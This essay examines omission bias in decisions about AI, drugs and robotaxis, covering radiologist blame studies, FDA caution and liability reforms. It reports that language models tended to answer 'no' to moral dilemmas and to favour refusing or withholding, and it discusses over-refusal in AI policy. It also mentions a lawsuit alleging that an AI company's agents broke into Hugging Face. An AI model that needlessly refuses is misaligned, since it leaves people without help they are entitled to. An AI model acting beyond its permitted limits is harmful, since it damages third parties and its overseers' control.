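In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that they blamed the radiologist more if an AI system had found it. Bernstein said that missing an abnormality the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI involved. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*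 adds that people judged the radiologist less harshly when they also learned how often the AI was wrong.

Blame also depends on how the hospital uses the tool. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up, published in March 2026, in which mock jurors considered a hypothetical malpractice case. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% thought the radiologist was at fault if he or she had read the scan once, with the AI's help, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it both with and without the AI. A second reading takes time, so hospitals may end up paying for readings that protect the radiologist more than the patient.

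These results give a cautious hospital a reason not to buy the tool. If the hospital has no AI, its records contain no AI flag for a lawyer to show the jury. Ruth Dale's family produced that evidence by running the tool afterwards, but most families would never think to do so.

None of these experiments tests whether people would blame the hospital for that decision. Tobia and colleagues state that their study does not cover doctors who received no AI advice. Bernstein's study included a radiologist working without AI, but participants were not asked whether somebody should have provided it. There seems to be no published experiment on blame for leaving a safer AI system unused, so the claim that people blame this less rests on studies of vaccines, salad dressing and trains. Researchers could easily test it by describing the same missed cancer to three groups, telling one that the hospital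 had used an AI tool that failed, another that it had left a better tool switched off, and the third that it had never bought one.

The bias may also affect the advice people get from AI models. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that large language models showed a stronger omission bias in moral dilemmas than people did. The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. A director who asked such a model whether to switch the mammogram tool on might be told no, and told no again if she asked whether to leave it off. The effect seemed to come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Newer models have since replaced those tested and may behave differently.

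### Victims with names

An institution can add to the bias even if nobody who works there has it. When a system in use kills someone, the victim is known, the death has a time and place, and there is usually a family who want an explanation. If a safer system is withheld, people die of the same causes as before, and nobody can tell which of them it would have saved. Ruth Dale's clinic fails about four women in each round of screening, but nobody can distinguish them from the other women whose cancers appear after an all-clear.

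Suppose an official must decide whether to approve a heart drug. There is a 90% chance that it is safe and will save 200 lives in its first year, and a 10% chance that it has a hidden defect and will kill 300 people before anyone notices. On average, approval saves 180 people and kills 30. But if the official cares about her job and expects each death from the drug to bring her ten times as much trouble as each death from its absence, she will count the 30 deaths as 300 and refuse, even if she understands the numbers.

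*Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* discusses drugs that healthy people take to think better. It argues that we may exaggerate the harm of introducing a new technology and overlook the harm of withholding it, such as the mistakes that more alert doctors would have avoided.

A company earns money from every subscriber to its chatbot, while a drug regulator earns nothing from the patients it saves. Fear of blame may therefore be a useful check on developers, who have a financial reason to hurry, but do more damage in hospitals and government agencies, which have no such reason.

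### Thalidomide and the drug lag

Drug regulators have argued about this for sixty years. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the safety data were poor and kept asking for more. While she waited, doctors in Germany and Australia realised that the drug was causing severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and in 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

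Kelsey was right and deserved her medal, but officials don't get medals for approving a good drug six months early. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained from it. Others replied that the decline had begun earlier, and that many of the drugs that never reached the market would have been useless.

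Around the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that useful drugs often reached British patients years before they reached Americans, a delay he called the drug lag. He estimated that one of them, a heart drug called practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Wardell's concern about delay still had merit, because similar drugs without those effects did prevent deaths after heart attacks, and the FDA did not approve one for that purpose until 1981.

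Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat tried to work out how strict the FDA should be. A clinical trial can mislead a regulator into approving a drug that doesn't work or rejecting one that does. By convention, regulators keep the chance of approving one that doesn't work at 2.5%, whatever the disease. Lowering that chance makes them more likely to reject one that does, unless the trial gets bigger.

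Suppose 100 drugs go to trial and half of them work. If the trials are small, a 2.5% limit on the chance that a useless drug passes might let through 25 of the 50 useful drugs and one useless one. Raising the limit to 25% would let through 45 useful drugs and about twelve useless ones. Patients would get 20 more useful drugs and 11 more useless ones. Raising the limit is worthwhile if rejecting a useful drug does at least as much harm as approving a useless one, but not if it does less than about half as much.

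Isakov and colleagues used data on the burden of each disease to estimate those harms. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the best limit was between about 24% and 28%, roughly ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the usual one. The FDA was therefore too cautious about some diseases and not cautious enough about others, because it applied one standard to all of them. An AI tool that suggests treatments to dying patients with no other options should likewise need less proof than one that screens healthy women.

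The strongest defence of strict approval is that it produces evidence of whether drugs work. Companies run expensive trials mainly because they can't sell the drug without them, and doctors' intuitions are a poor substitute. In the 1980s American doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, since patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. When researchers ran a large trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo. Strict approval also lets patients trust a new drug without studying it themselves. The model by Isakov and colleagues leaves out this trust. If a quarter of useless cancer drugs were approved, doctors might stop trusting the ones that work.

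That defence justifies requiring trials, but not taking longer than necessary to review the results. It is also much weaker for a system such as Waymo's, because most of the evidence about it comes from its use.

Victims of delay made themselves visible in October 1988, when more than a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to new drugs. They knew they had the disease, that it would probably kill them, and which drugs were awaiting approval. The FDA soon made it easier to get drugs for life-threatening diseases early. Women whose cancers a clinic will miss next year can't organise like that, because they don't yet know they will be affected.

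### The same pattern in AI policy

American robotaxi companies must report their crashes to the federal regulator, but nobody files a report when a car brakes for a pedestrian whom a human driver would have hit. The companies don't have to report their miles either, so the public regularly hears about crashes but, apart from Waymo's own figures, has almost nothing to compare them with.

Local limits on driverless cars tend to have the same gap. In 2025 Boston city councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle. The rule would protect some drivers' jobs, which was one of its aims, and might prevent a few accidents. But it would also make rides more expensive, so some people would keep driving themselves. To know whether the rule saves lives, a council has to count those people's crashes too. If California had barred Waymo from ordinary streets as well as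 freeways in November 2026, the resulting injuries would have looked like any other traffic injuries.

The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies also focus mostly on the risks of releasing a model. They list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the tests and safeguards a model needs before release. They generally don't include a way for the company to notice that it has held a useful model back for too long. This is reasonable when the danger is an irreversible catastrophe. It makes less sense for a safeguard that a company has finished but not switched on, because the delay prolongs the risk that the safeguard was built to reduce.

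California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face that July. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No state has a comparable way to sue a laboratory for withholding a defensive tool. But the suit is poor evidence of omission bias, because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack. The state is accusing OpenAI of omitting a precaution in its own dangerous activity, which deserves more blame than failing to help a stranger.

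Some policies also treat withholding as a risk. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, warns against excessive caution and says that failing to help usually has a downside, even when it is justified. A model trained on it should be less likely to assume that refusing to answer a frightened patient's question about a drug is automatically safe. The constitution still has some asymmetry, because its few absolute rules only forbid actions, so Claude can always obey all of them by refusing. That seems sensible for rules about weapons of mass destruction, where a mistaken refusal usually does far less damage than mistaken help. In April 2025 the White House budget office also told federal agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to using AI, while requiring extra checks for uses that could seriously affect people.

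### Ways to correct the imbalance

The most direct remedy is to require the safer system. In April 2024 the American road safety regulator ordered carmakers to fit automatic emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians, to all new cars and light trucks. It estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. Once such a rule is in force, a carmaker that leaves the system out breaks the law, even if nobody can identify a particular person the system would have saved.

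A mandate works only for a well-understood device that does a narrow job. The rule gave manufacturers until September 2029, even though 20 of them had promised in 2016 to make a simpler version standard by 2022. A mandate for a particular mammogram tool would probably be out of date before it took effect. A better rule for fast-changing software would set a level of performance, such as the share of known cancers a clinic must detect, and let the clinic decide how to reach it.

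Regulators could also publish an estimate of the harm each delay causes. If the FDA announced that a drug would save 2,000 people a year, it would also have to say how many had probably died for lack of it during the last year of its review. The experiment on brain damage suggests that this could help, since most people chose the less harmful option when they saw both risks together. The regulator or an independent body should make the estimate, because the company that sells the product would make it too high. It should be published next to the harm that a hidden fault might do, so that it doesn't bias people towards approval.

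Time limits have a mixed record. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide most applications by a deadline, now ten months for ordinary drugs and six for urgent ones. Reviews became much faster. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before their deadlines had more safety problems later, which suggests some reviewers had rushed. The FDA disputed their data. For AI, it would be safer to make a regulator that misses a deadline explain publicly what it still needs to know than to approve the system automatically. The regulator would then have to answer for the delay, which regulators seldom do now.

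Liability causes part of the problem. Baron and Ritov noted that drug companies were liable for harm from even well-made compulsory vaccines but not for failing to make any. By the mid-1980s, lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the American market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, paid for by a small tax on each dose, that compensates people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. Congress also made the manufacturers harder to sue.

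A similar safe harbour could work for medical AI. Suppose a hospital screens 20,000 women a year with a mammogram tool that spares six of them a late diagnosis but causes a late diagnosis for two others, whose cancers the radiologists would have caught. A levy of £15 a scan would pay those two women £150,000 each. They would get the money without a trial, and the director's fear of two lawsuits would no longer outweigh the benefit to six women who will never know the tool helped them. The hospital should be protected only if it tests the tool on its own patients and reports the tool's failures, and it should lose that protection if it ignores a known fault. The protection should not cover a hospital that has a good tool but doesn't use it.
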